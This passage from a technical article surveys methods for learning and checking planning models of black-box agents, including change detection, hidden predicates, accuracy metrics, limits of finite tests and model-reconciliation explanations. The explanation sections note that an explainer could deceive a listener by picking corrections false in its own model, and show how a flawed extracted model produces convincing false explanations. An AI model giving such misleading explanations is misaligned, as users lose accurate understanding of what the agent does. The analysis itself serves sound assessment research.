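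The paper's theorem guarantees that the final model is consistent with every trace and every answer. But a model can be consistent with all of them and still miss that the agent has lost an ability, just as the old model was consistent with the handbrake trace. Nayyar and colleagues add that some finite set of observations would always be enough to make the model completely correct, but a user can't tell whether the recorded traces include that set.

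### How many questions it saves

The researchers tested DAAISy on six planning benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used its own model as the updated agent and made six "old" models by changing slots at random. DAAISy received a single trace of ten actions, in which the agent solved a problem using a planner that guarantees the shortest plan, so the assumption about short plans held exactly.

The table shows the average number of questions when half the slots had changed. The figures for starting from scratch are how many questions the Agent Interrogation Algorithm needed to match DAAISy's accuracy.

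| | Slots | Questions from scratch | Questions with DAAISy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gripper** | 20 | 15.0 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| **Miconic** | 36 | 32.0 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| **Satellite** | 50 | 34.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| **Blocksworld** | 52 | 40.0 | 11.4 | 3.5 |
| **Termes** | 134 | 115.0 | 27.0 | 4.3 |
| **Rovers** | 402 | 316.0 | 61.0 | 5.2 |

Gripper and Rovers have fewer slots here than in the earlier experiments, presumably because this count leaves out combinations of the wrong type, such as a truck being at a package. In their slides for a workshop version, *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems* (2022), the researchers summarise the reduction as up to five times fewer questions.

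The models learned with these savings were not always accurate. For Gripper and Blocksworld, they were nearly perfect when at most 40% of the slots had changed. When more than half had changed, accuracy was still at least 70% in five of the six benchmarks, and when every slot had changed, it was at least 50% in all six. An old model with half its slots changed is already 50% accurate before anyone asks a question, so reaching 70% means correcting only two-fifths of the changes. In Rovers, that would leave about 120 slots wrong.

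The errors are in slots that DAAISy never marked. It asks no questions about those slots, which is part of the reason it needs fewer questions overall. DAAISy stops when it runs out of marked slots, whereas the Agent Interrogation Algorithm reaches 100% accuracy if allowed to finish. A manager who needs to be sure that nothing else has changed has to ask about every slot, which eliminates the saving in questions.

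It also shrinks as the agent changes more, because more slots are marked. Nayyar and colleagues do not establish how much change would make it better to start again. Their random changes are also an odd substitute for a real update, because they are spread over all the actions and some are likely to show up even in a short trace. A real update might alter one rarely used action, and a ten-step trace without that action would not reveal the change.

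### Change or bad luck

If outcomes are deterministic, a result that contradicts the old model proves the model wrong, but if outcomes vary, the result may be due to chance.

In software testing, *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) handles both systems that change and systems that give noisy answers by storing the answers separately from the model. When a new answer contradicts an old one, the framework removes only the conflicting information and rebuilds the model from the remaining answers, without repeating the tests that produced them. It can keep the most recent answer, which suits a system that has changed, or the most frequent one, which suits a noisy system. In experiments with noise, it succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the usual approach of repeating each question and taking the majority answer. But someone has to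 choose which rule to use, and so has to know whether to expect change or noise.

In *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings*, Karia, Verma and colleagues (2024) use a statistical test to detect change. Their program, CLaP, is part of the agent. It learns a model of a changing world by asking the same kind of questions as QACE, then plans with that model. An outside assessor could use the same test.

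CLaP compares every step with its model. If the model had ruled out what happened, CLaP reopens the slots responsible and designs new questions about them. If the outcome was possible, CLaP adds it to a count. Once it has counted more than 100 outcomes of an action, it checks whether they still match the model's probabilities:

```
χ²  =  Σ (observed − expected)² / expected
```

Suppose a model of a warehouse robot gives a pick-up a 90% chance of success, and then the robot's gripper becomes slippery. In 120 attempts, the model predicts 108 successes and 12 failures, but the robot succeeds 100 times and fails 20 times. The formula gives 64/108 + 64/12, or about 5.9. With two possible outcomes, chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so CLaP replaces the old probabilities with the new frequencies, 83% and 17%.

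CLaP repeats this test as new outcomes come in, so it will sometimes wrongly detect a change. These errors do little harm to CLaP, because the replacement probabilities come from more than 100 real attempts. They would be a bigger problem for an assessor that warned the manager every time it detected a change.

The researchers tested CLaP on four benchmarks with simulated chance, running five tasks in sequence on each. With each new task, they changed the preconditions or effects of a randomly chosen action without signalling the change to the program. Each task was limited to 100,000 steps. They compared CLaP with other methods, including Adaptive QACE, which relearned the whole model whenever it detected a contradiction, and Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that builds no model.

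CLaP completed far more tasks than either in three of the benchmarks, and its plans were nearly as good as those of a planner that had the true model. In Elevators, some actions irrelevant to the task could now be performed only after very long sequences of steps. Adaptive QACE used up its budget trying to relearn them and did worse than Q-learning. CLaP did not try to relearn them, because it repairs a part of the model only when something contradicts that part or its plans stop working. CLaP brought no real gain in the small Tireworld benchmark, where the model has only two actions and is easy to relearn.

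A separate test changed only the probabilities. In one task, pulling the first of two levers reached the goal 80% of the time and pulling the second 20%. In the next task, these figures became 10% and 90%. Both outcomes were still possible for both levers, so Adaptive QACE detected no contradiction and kept pulling the first. CLaP switched to the second, and Adaptive QACE's results were nine times worse than CLaP's.

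Karia and colleagues prove that CLaP's model gets closer to the true one during any period when the world stays the same. Their measure of closeness compares only which transitions each model allows, so the theorem doesn't cover the probabilities. The experiments also kept the world fixed for 100,000 steps at a time, so they didn't test gradual change, such as a gripper that gets slightly more slippery every day.

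CLaP repairs only what it needs to, which is sensible for an agent completing tasks but less so for an assessor. If the robot has gained the ability to open a locked storeroom, the manager would want to know, but CLaP may never detect the change as long as its usual plans work.

### Noticing an unannounced change

DAAISy runs only when someone suspects a change and starts it, so the manager needs another way to detect changes that happen without notice. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) describes a method that looks for shifts in the sequences of states an agent passes through. The method needs no model and no questions, but the sequences may also shift because the agent's tasks have changed.

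Another option is to repeat a random sample of the old questions at regular intervals. If 5% of the slots have changed and each question tests one slot, 60 questions have a 95% chance of finding at least one change. The share of changed answers would give a rough estimate of how much of the model is out of date, which would help the manager decide whether to repair it or start again. Unlike DAAISy's traces, the sample doesn't depend on the agent planning well or happening to use the action that changed.

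Once there is evidence that the agent has changed, other programs could suggest repairs to its model. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses only language models to repair lifted planning models. An interrogator would still have to test such repairs on the agent.

An update can also involve something that the old vocabulary can't express, such as a new sensor that stops the robot near children, so DAAISy would have no slot to mark. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) presents an agent that repairs its model whenever a prediction fails and can add new predicates in the process. The agent builds this model for its own use in MiniHack, a set of dungeon-game environments, and a manager might find the invented predicates as hard to read as SIFT's.

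Retraining a neural network may be the hardest case for all of these methods. DAAISy can ask fewer questions because an update usually leaves most of the old model intact, which is plausible when an engineer edits one part of a robot's software. But retraining can adjust every weight in the network. For an agent like the one in MiniGrid, which could fetch a key from some quarters of the grid and not from others, retraining might cause many small changes across hundreds of grounded rules, with no common cause that a short trace could reveal.

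## When can an extracted model be trusted?

The convergence theorems for these programs hold only if the vocabulary can express what the agent does and the interrogator sees the whole state, reads every predicate correctly and runs enough tests. A manager who uses the model outside the simulator also needs the simulator to match reality and the agent to behave as it did under test. Any of these conditions can fail without an obvious sign in the model.

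### A vocabulary with no word for charge

Suppose a robot lifts an object whenever its battery is above 20%, and never otherwise. The user's vocabulary covers where things are and what the robot is holding, but has no predicate for charge. In 90% of the test runs, the battery happens to start above 20%. A program that allows for chance, such as QACE or PCML, could then learn this entry:

```
lift an object
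   if the robot is next to it and the gripper is empty:
        90%  the robot holds the object
        10%  nothing changes
```

This robot behaves deterministically. It failed 10% of its test runs because they started with a low battery, so the learned success probability of 0.9 is the share of test runs that started charged. If the robot later works evenings, when only 40% of runs start charged, it will succeed 40% of the time. More testing under the same conditions wouldn't correct the estimate for evenings, since 10,000 runs would only narrow it to 0.9 ± 0.006.

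The entry can mislead even in the daytime, when 90% is the right figure for a single lift. Suppose the manager wants several lifts in one run, and the battery level barely changes between them.

| | Model's prediction | True rate, 90% start charged | True rate, 40% start charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One lift** | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| **Three lifts in a row** | 73% | 90% | 40% |
| **At least one success in three tries** | 99.9% | 90% | 40% |

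The model treats the three attempts as independent, but the battery makes them succeed or fail together. Variational distance compares single transitions, so it would be close to zero for this model in the daytime.

An easy way to catch this problem is to have the robot try twice in the same run. If the attempts were independent, 18% of these pairs would contain one success and one failure. If the battery were the hidden cause, almost none would, and 50 pairs would be plenty to show the difference. The check works only when the hidden condition lasts from one attempt to the next.

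PCML's way of repeating tests makes the problem worse. Bramblett and colleagues run each query 25 times from one saved simulator state. Every run starts with the same battery level, so the first lift either succeeds in all 25 runs or fails in all of them, and the runs provide little more information about a hidden condition like this than a single run would. If PCML tested lifting from one state with a charged battery and one with a flat battery, it would learn a 50% probability of success.

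Returning the cautious model also doesn't protect the user from differences that the vocabulary can't express, such as whether a robot's battery is charged. Stern and Juba's method learns from successful lifts, all of which had a charged battery, but it can't list the charged battery as a precondition because it has no predicate for it. Its "safe" model therefore allows lifting with a flat battery. PCML's pessimistic model makes no prediction about described states it hasn't tried, but a charged robot and a flat one have the same description, so trying a lift with one leads to a prediction for both.

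A tester who can at least record the battery level can correct the estimate by reweighting the tests. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies how to estimate a system's performance in several environments from one set of tests. Its method weights each run by how common its conditions are in the target environment relative to the tests. Low-battery runs make up 10% of the tests but 60% of evening work, so each gets a weight of 6. Each charged run gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. All 90 successes in the 100 runs came from charged runs, so the estimated evening success rate is 90 × (0.4/0.9) / 100, which is the correct 40%.

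This estimate is unreliable because it depends on ten low-battery runs. By the paper's measure of overlap, it needs about 3.8 times as many runs as testing directly under evening conditions. If the tester started 60% of the runs with a charged battery and 40% with a flat one, the same runs could be used for both day and evening, and would number less than 1.4 times those needed to test either one directly. But someone first has to suspect that the battery matters and know how often it will be low in use.

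### Inventing the missing predicate

A program can also look for the predicates itself. Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, start with a robot that has a few black-box skills, such as picking and stacking, and with no predicates at all. Their program can see whether a skill succeeded, and it repeats these steps:

1. Run sequences of skills, chosen to give a mix of successes and failures and to cover pairs of skills it has rarely tried together.
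2. Look for a success and a failure of the same skill that the current model can't tell apart.
3. Give the language model GPT-5 the images from both runs and ask for a predicate that separates them.
4. Keep the predicate if it helps to explain all the runs so far.

GPT-5 also reads the images to decide whether each predicate is true. In a simulated kitchen, the resulting models solved 74% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, while a human expert's model solved 81% and 58%. When the researchers skipped step 2 and asked GPT-5 for predicates from all the images at once, the figures fell to 23% and 2%. The search for contrasting runs therefore seems to matter more than GPT-5's general knowledge.

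Predicates that can describe every state may still be awkward for learning rules. Yang and colleagues also tried learning with the simulator's built-in predicates and their true values. These predicates can describe any state in the simulator, but this approach solved only 22% of the hard problems, compared with 79% of the easy ones, and recognised only 42% of the impossible tasks as impossible.

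The flat battery would trigger step 2, because the robot would lift an object in one run and fail in another that looked the same. Step 3 would depend on what the camera shows. If the robot has a charge light, GPT-5 might detect it. Otherwise, GPT-5 could propose something that only correlates with a low battery, such as darkness outside the window, and this might explain enough runs to pass step 4.

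One predicate learned in the real-robot experiments may only be a stand-in for the true precondition. In the learned model, the robot's right arm can pick up a knife only if the knife is in a container, while the human expert's model requires the knife to be upright. Both rules fit a robot that can take a knife out of a jar but can't pick it up again after dropping it on the table. Testing the robot with a knife lying flat in a tray would show which rule is right.

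SkillWrapper also assumes that outcomes are deterministic, so it treats any unexplained failure as a sign of a missing predicate. If a gripper slipped at random, SkillWrapper would search for a predicate that doesn't exist. QACE attributes unexplained failures to chance. If an action failed because the battery was flat, and no predicate represented the battery's charge, QACE would model the failure as random.

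### Hidden values and misread ones

Now suppose the vocabulary does include a predicate for charge, but no sensor reports its value. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) shows that no safe model can then allow any action. Lifting might require a charged battery, a flat one, or neither, and the learner can never tell which from the traces.

A model that forbids every action is useless, but it is less dangerous than one that allows lifting with a flat battery. Users therefore have reason to include a predicate that might matter even if nobody can measure it yet, because a cautious learner can account for an unknown value but not for a missing predicate.

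Learning becomes possible again when the sensor works some of the time. Le and colleagues' simpler program, PI-SAM, applies Stern and Juba's rules to a statement only when its value is visible both before and after the action. If it were visible only before, the program could rule the statement out as a precondition, but it might miss that the action changes it. The number of traces that PI-SAM needs is

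```
m  ≥  (1 / (ε · η)) · (2 ln 3 · |A| · |F| + ln(1/δ))
```

Here |A| is the number of actions and |F| the number of statements. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model will fail on at most a fraction ε of new problems from the same source. The new term, η, sets a condition on the traces: whenever an action runs without something it doesn't need, they must show this with probability at least η. With 6 actions, 18 statements, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2,403 traces if everything is visible. If each statement is visible half the time, independently before and after the action, η is 0.25 and the number rises to 9,612.

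Random gaps like these are easier to handle than systematic ones. If a camera records nothing when the lights are off, the traces will never show the robot lifting something in the dark. In the formula, η is then zero, and "lights on" will remain a precondition however many traces there are.

Wrong readings do more damage than missing ones. Yang and colleagues point out that a single wrong predicate can make a plan fail. They checked GPT-5's readings by hand and found 86.7% of them correct in one real-robot experiment and 98.5% in another. In the first, all the planning failures came from two predicates, whether the gripper was empty and whether it held a given object. GPT-5 read each one correctly only 60% of the time, possibly because a sponge was too close in colour to the background.

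Even 98.5% accuracy is too low for Stern and Juba's rule, which never restores a precondition it has deleted. Suppose a real precondition is true in all of 100 successful lifts, and each reading has an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong. There is a 78% chance that at least one reading will show the precondition as false, and the rule will then delete it. After 300 lifts, the chance is 99%, so more data makes the model less safe when readings are noisy.

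Noise-tolerant programs allow for errors in individual readings. SkillWrapper scores a predicate on all the runs together and drops small groups of unusual results as probable errors. Xi and colleagues use a solver to correct readings that contradict the logic of planning, and gradually give older corrections less weight because they came from a less accurate network.

Both approaches work best when the errors are scattered. If the camera misreads the sponge every time, the errors are consistent and look like a fact about the world. Dropping unusual results can also remove real ones. A program that discarded anything seen in only 1% of runs would miss that a robot breaks one glass in a hundred. Xi and colleagues assume that each image fully determines the state and that the first and last states are known exactly, so their method wouldn't help with the battery.

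### Leaving the simulator

The interrogator learns how the agent and the simulator behave together. If wet glasses never slip in the simulator, the model won't include slipping, no matter how good the questions are. Small differences also add up over a long plan. If the real world departs from the simulator in 1% of steps, a 30-step plan has a 26% chance of including at least one such step.

A manager can estimate how often the simulator differs from the real robot by repeating some of the tests on the robot. If about 300 randomly chosen steps all match the simulator, the manager can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of steps of that kind differ. This takes little work with a café robot, but it may not be possible with the agents that most need a simulator, since people often use simulators because real trials are dangerous.

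The agent may also behave differently in use than it did during testing. Test results alone can't rule this out because, as Wu and colleagues point out, any finite record also fits a system that differs in any way at all on untested tasks.

### Which measure of accuracy?

Even when every assumption holds, a model learned from limited data will contain errors, and whether they matter depends on what the model is for. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, 2025) sorts the measures researchers use into three families. Measures of syntactic similarity compare the text of the learned model with that of the true one. Measures of predictive power test whether the model correctly predicts which actions will work in a given state and what they will change. Measures of problem-solving ability test whether a planner using the model finds plans that work.

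The usual scores for syntactic similarity are precision and recall. Precision is the share of learned preconditions that are real, and recall is the share of real preconditions that the program found. Suppose unloading requires the truck to be at the location and the package to be in the truck, but the learned model requires both the truck and the package to be at the location. Precision and recall are both 50%. A robot following this model would try to unload packages that are already on the ground, and never the ones in the truck.

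Stern and colleagues tested four learning programs on 20 planning domains, with ten training traces and up to ten test problems in each. The most useful comparison is between SAM, a version of Stern and Juba's cautious method, and OffLAM, which assumes, correctly for these domains, that preconditions are never negative.

| | Precision | Recall | Problems solved | Problems with a false plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
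| **Goldminer, SAM** | 39% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| **Goldminer, OffLAM** | 80% | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| **Childsnack, SAM** | 63% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| **Childsnack, OffLAM** | 97% | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| **NoMystery, SAM** | 66% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **NoMystery, OffLAM** | 94% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

SAM's model of Goldminer looks worse than OffLAM's, but it solved every problem, while OffLAM's solved none. Both programs missed that one action makes a certain statement false, because the traces never showed this effect. OffLAM's plans failed because later actions depended on this effect. SAM's plans stayed valid because its model required the statement to be false already before the action, just as the cautious model requires the hazard lights to be on already. In Childsnack, OffLAM missed a single precondition about a fixed object that only SAM can represent.

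SAM's caution can leave problems unsolved. In the NoMystery domain, whenever its model allowed an action, the action worked, but the model also ruled out a third of the actions that were possible in the test states. As a result, SAM solved no problems there. It also solved none in TPP and only 10% in Elevators. It never produced a false plan in any domain, as its safety proof guarantees when the readings are complete and correct.

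Learners designed to tolerate noise may also miss more of the real preconditions. ROSAME, the learner inside Xi and colleagues' program, found fewer of them in several domains, and Stern and colleagues think this is probably because it is designed to allow for noisy data. The test traces had no noise, and nobody tuned ROSAME for them. But NOLAM, which can also handle noise, did about as well as SAM.

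An extra precondition can be harmless, as *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) also points out. In the learned model of Yang and colleagues' two-armed robot, a jar must be closed before the left arm can pick it up, a rule that the expert's model does not include. The robot can open a jar only while holding it and has no skill for putting it down again, so the extra rule matters only if somebody leaves an open jar on the table.

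Predictive power avoids this problem, but it measures the model on a fixed set of states, and Stern and colleagues warn that a planner can seek out the states where the model is wrong. Suppose a warehouse model is right about 999 of 1,000 transitions, and its one mistake is a door that doesn't exist. If the door would be a shortcut, a planner looking for the shortest route will choose it every time.

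A model can also succeed at planning despite making false predictions, so *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* reports predictive power in addition to its main results. Planning success also depends on the planner, the time limit and the choice of problems. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) compares how the learned and true models behave on three problems larger than the one used for training.

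A model can also score well on some measures by making no predictions. By convention, an action that the model never allows gets a precision of 100% and a recall of zero. In Yang and colleagues' kitchen experiment, a version of the program that explored at random correctly classified every impossible task as impossible, but solved only 4% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones.

A manager with a black-box robot has no true model to compare the learned one with, so syntactic similarity can't be measured. The other two families of metrics need only an environment for testing actions and plans, and according to AMLGym's *Metrics* page, Stern and colleagues' public toolkit can compare a learned model with a simulator. The share of false plans matters most if the manager wants to use the model's plans. If the manager wants to know what the robot might be able to do, recall in predicting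 which actions will work is the relevant measure, because a model that wrongly rules out actions makes the robot seem less capable than it is.

### What finite tests can prove

All these scores come from a finite number of tests. Wu and colleagues prove that such tests can't in general establish how many mistakes a system makes across all its possible inputs, even if the system is a fairly small Boolean circuit. A Boolean circuit is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates that turns a row of n input bits into one output bit. Let an output of 1 mean that the system fails on that input. The tester may choose any inputs, and wants to estimate the total number of failures to within M. According to the theorem, no method using at most T tests can do this reliably for every circuit if

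```
T · (2M + 1)  ≤  2^(n−2)
```

The proof compares two systems that take 30 input bits, which gives about 1.07 billion possible inputs. System A never fails, and System B fails on 267 inputs in a row, starting at a random place. A million tests have less than a 25% chance of hitting one of those 267. If they all miss, the tester sees a million successes from either system and has to give the same estimate of the number of failing inputs for both. No single number is within 133 of both 0 and 267, so the estimate is off by more than 133 for at least one system.

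Limiting the size of the circuit doesn't help, because System B only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers, which takes few gates. The theorem applies even when the number of questions exceeds the length of a full description of the circuit.

A failure on 267 inputs in a billion is rare, and a tester can still show that failures are rare despite the theorem. If a million randomly chosen tests all succeed, the failure rate on random inputs is almost certainly below a few in a million. But the tester can't show that the system never fails. This matters when the inputs in use are not random. A robot that fails only on one unusual kind of package will fail on every package if a customer sends only that kind.

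This result does not contradict the convergence theorems. PCML's theorems assume that the interrogator has seen every possible effect of every capability in every described state. For the circuit, this would mean testing all 2<sup>n</sup> inputs, and the inequality would then no longer hold. A finite vocabulary makes such exhaustive testing possible in principle, but there are usually too many states to test.

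The Agent Interrogation Algorithm needs far fewer tests because it assumes that every action's preconditions are a simple list joined by "and". If they are, the interrogator can find them all by starting from a state in which the action works and changing one statement at a time. System B's failures don't fit such a list. Wu and colleagues give a similar example of structure that makes testing easy, the parity function, which reports whether an odd number of certain input bits are on. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss a wrong one only about one time in a thousand.

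Probabilistic models also need restrictions. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) presents an algorithm for which the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as long as each action has a small, fixed number of possible sets of effects. Many standard benchmarks satisfy this condition, but an agent as erratic as SayCan might not.

Black-box tests can't confirm that an agent satisfies these restrictions, because an agent could follow simple rules in every tested state and break them in a few untested ones. Assuming that it does satisfy them is reasonable for a planning program whose designer wrote its rules in STRIPS, but much harder to defend for a neural network like the MiniGrid agent.

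Wu and colleagues recommend that any certificate state the assumptions about the tasks it covers. For an extracted model, that would mean publishing the model with its vocabulary, the start states and the number of runs behind each entry. A manager who saw that nearly all the lifting tests began with a full battery might then ask whether the results hold in the evening, when the battery is lower.

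## How does an extracted model support explanation?

Suppose a delivery robot takes the ring road and reaches a customer in 25 minutes, although a shorter road would take ten, and the user wants to know why. There may be a good reason, but an answer that describes the software's calculations assumes that the user has the same information as the robot. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call such an answer a soliloquy. They argue that a plan puzzles a person because the person's model of the situation differs from the one used to make the plan, so an explanation should correct the person's model.

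### Correcting the listener's model

Model reconciliation uses two models in the same planning language, the agent's own model and the listener's model of the agent. Each contains the start state, the goal, and the actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. The agent's plan has the lowest possible total cost in its own model, but looks wasteful or even impossible in the listener's model. An explanation is a set of corrections to the listener's model, each adding or removing one item.

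Let R be the agent's model, H the listener's model and π the agent's plan. The shortest complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections E that satisfies two conditions:

```
cost of π in (H + E)  =  cost of the cheapest plan in (H + E)
every correction in E agrees with R
```

The first condition means that the listener can no longer think of a better plan. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without the second, a program could deceive the listener by picking corrections that are false according to its own model.

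In the example, a barrier on the short road opens only for vehicles with a permit, and the robot has none. The user knows that the robot has no permit but has never heard of the barrier, so the fastest plan in the user's model uses the short road and takes ten minutes. If we add the precondition "driving the short road requires a permit", that plan stops working and the ring road becomes the fastest route. This one correction explains the robot's plan. The user may be wrong about many other things, such as how the robot's gripper works, but the explanation leaves them out because they don't affect the choice of route.

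To find the smallest set of corrections, the program searches outwards from the listener's model and looks for the optimal plan after each correction. The researchers tested this on three planning benchmarks, where they made the listener's model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the agent's. In Blocksworld, two or three corrections were enough to explain a plan when the models differed in ten places. In Logistics, the models differed in five places and the explanations needed four or five corrections, so they were little or no shorter than a full list of the differences.

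The search takes much longer as the models differ more. One Blocksworld problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the test for an optimal plan with simpler checks, but it can stop too early. In two of the four Logistics problems, it returned three corrections when the minimum was five, so the listener's model still allowed a better plan after the explanation.

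### Explanations that stop working

A complete explanation can fail when the user learns something else that is true. Suppose the depot has an office that issues permits, and visiting it takes 20 minutes. The user knows the office exists but doesn't know that it issues permits, and thinks a visit takes five minutes.

| What the user has learned | Quickest route in the user's model | Does the ring road make sense? |
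|---|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | short road, 10 minutes | no |
| **The short road needs a permit** | ring road, 25 minutes | yes |
| **Also that the office issues permits** | office, then short road, 15 minutes | no |
| **The permit rule and the 20-minute visit** | ring road, 25 minutes | yes |
| **All three facts** | ring road, 25 minutes | yes |

The permit rule alone explains the plan only until the user learns what the office does. An explanation that mentions both the permit rule and the 20-minute visit still holds after that, because going through the office would take 30 minutes. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if the plan remains optimal no matter what further corrections bring the listener's model closer to the agent's. In their Blocksworld tests, the shortest monotonic explanations had three to five corrections.

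A customer waiting for a parcel probably needs only the permit rule, whereas a manager who will keep learning about the robot is better off with the longer explanation. Several explanations may tie for shortest. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value explanations differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

People seem to accept explanations of this kind. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) summarises user studies with plans drawn on maps, in which participants understood such explanations and thought them necessary. But people can also understand and accept false explanations.

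### How a false precondition becomes a false explanation

The definition assumes that R is the agent's actual model. For a black-box agent, the program would have to use an extracted model instead, and the second condition would then ensure only that the corrections agree with that model.

Suppose there is no barrier and the short road is open to everyone. The extracted model comes from recordings in which a human operator drove the robot, and the operator always had a permit. As with the full tank, the learner keeps "has a permit" as a precondition. When the robot drives itself, it takes the ring road because its software avoids cobbles. The user asks why, and the program compares the two models, finds the permit rule, adds it to the user's model, and confirms that the ring road is now the cheapest route. It could then print this explanation:

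"The robot took the ring road because the short road requires a permit, and the robot does not have one."

This is exactly what it would print if the barrier existed. The explanation is short and complete, and it could even be monotonic, because that property protects only against further corrections from the same extracted model. The user might buy a permit and find that the robot still takes the ring road.

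The user was right that the short road needs no permit, and the program replaced a true belief with a false one. This can easily happen because explanations include only points where the two models differ. Suppose an extracted model has one mistake, and the user is wrong about five other slots. The models then differ in six places, and the user is right about one of them. If the user has no false beliefs, the only difference is the model's mistake, so any correction the program offers will be false.

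A missing precondition causes a different problem. If the barrier is real but the extracted model leaves it out, the short road is the best route in both models. No correction can then make the ring road look best, so the program finds no explanation. The user at least learns that the model may be wrong or that the robot doesn't always take the best route.

Cautious models, such as Stern and Juba's or PCML's pessimistic one, are safe for planning but risky for explaining, because they can rule out an alternative that nobody has tried. A program that also keeps the optimistic model could check the explanation against both. If the short road is possible in the optimistic model but not in the pessimistic one, the program should say that nobody has tried that road without a permit.

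Explanation by reconciliation also assumes that the agent plans well. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions whether explanations need optimal plans. The GPT-4.1-mini agent in MiniGrid sometimes picks up a key it doesn't need. If picking up a key has a cost, that plan is not the cheapest in any correct model, so no set of true corrections can justify it. The right explanation is that the agent made a mistake, but that doesn't count as an explanation under this definition.

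### Answering one question without a full model

A user who asks about the short road needs only the part of the robot's model that answers the question. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) learn just that part for questions of the form "why not this plan?" The user proposes an alternative plan, called a foil, and the program shows that it either fails or costs more than the agent's plan.

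Their main example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key. If the user asks why it doesn't just walk left, the program tries that in the agent's internal model or simulator and finds that the move fails. It then looks for a missing precondition:

1. List the user's concepts that are false in the state where the action failed.
2. Take random walks from states in the agent's plan or the foil, and look for other states in which the action works.
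3. Whenever the action works although a listed concept is false, remove that concept from the list.
4. Report a remaining concept as the reason for the failure.

Here the answer is that moving left requires there to be no skull on the left. The third step is Stern and Juba's elimination rule, applied to a single action near a single plan. If the list becomes empty, the program reports that the user's vocabulary is too small to explain the failure. This is useful when, for example, a robot fails to lift an object because its battery is flat and the vocabulary has no predicate for charge. The program can then ask for more concepts instead of presenting the failure as chance.

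When a foil works but costs too much, the program learns the minimum cost of an action under certain conditions. As an example, the researchers add an attack move to the game. The agent's whole plan costs 20, and the explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

The program also estimates how likely it is that a concept is really a precondition. Suppose a concept is true in a share p of all sampled states, and q is the probability, before the next observation, that it is not a precondition. If the action then works in a state where the concept is true, the new probability that it is not a precondition is

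```
p · q / (p · q + 1 − q)
```

If we start at q = 0.5 and the concept is true in half of all states, ten such observations raise the probability that the concept is a precondition to 99.9%. If the concept is true in 99% of all states, even 100 observations raise the probability only to 73%, because a concept that is almost always true will usually be true when the action works, whether or not it is a precondition.

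The formula assumes that irrelevant concepts are as common in states where the action works as they are elsewhere. A robot that always refuels before loading breaks this assumption. If its tank is full at every loading but only half the time overall, ten recorded loadings would give 99.9% confidence in the false conclusion that loading requires a full tank. Random walks should largely avoid this problem, since they don't follow the robot's usual behavior. When Sreedharan and colleagues checked the assumption in one of their test games, the frequencies differed by less than two percentage points.

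### Tests of these explanations

The researchers tested the program on four foils in *Montezuma's Revenge* and three in modified versions of Sokoban. In one version of Sokoban, the player has to turn on a switch before pushing a box. In the others, pushing carries a higher penalty when the switch is off or when the player is in certain cells. The program found the expected explanation every time. Students who had played Sokoban supplied the concepts for it, which is more realistic than having the researchers supply them. But the researchers wrote all the foils, and for *Montezuma's Revenge* they also chose concepts that included the right answers.

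The classifiers that detected the concepts were more than 99% accurate on average, but when one contrary reading was enough to eliminate a concept, their mistakes sometimes removed the true precondition. The program therefore lowers a concept's probability after a contrary reading and removes the concept only if its probability falls below 1%.

The confidence estimates were less impressive. For three of the four *Montezuma's Revenge* questions, the program gave the right answer a probability of only about 50%, because the concepts were true in most states. The highest probability was 86%, so a user who required 90% confidence would have received no answer to any of the four. The estimate also doesn't account for the program having eliminated every rival concept by the end, which should raise confidence in the last one if the vocabulary is complete.

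In the first user study, 19 of 20 students preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that only pointed out the failed action. Another 20 compared explanations of cost. Sixteen of them preferred the concept-based version according to the main text, but 14 according to the appendix. The difference matters because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 about 1% of the time, but one at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time.

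The second study tested whether explanations help people complete a task. Participants played the Sokoban game with the switch, and whenever they tried an impossible move, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group saw the missing precondition, while the other saw a saliency map, a picture that highlights the areas that most affect a neural network's output.

| | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
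|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing precondition** | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| **Saliency map** | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The result is good evidence that naming a precondition is more useful than highlighting part of the screen, but telling players that the switch must be on also gives away most of the solution. The participants were solving the game themselves, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations would help them predict or judge an agent.

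All the explanations in these studies were correct. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that their guarantees assume the agent acts according to its own model, and that otherwise an explanation could lead people to trust the agent too much. A study that included some false preconditions in its explanations would show how often people notice them.

### Finding out what the listener believes

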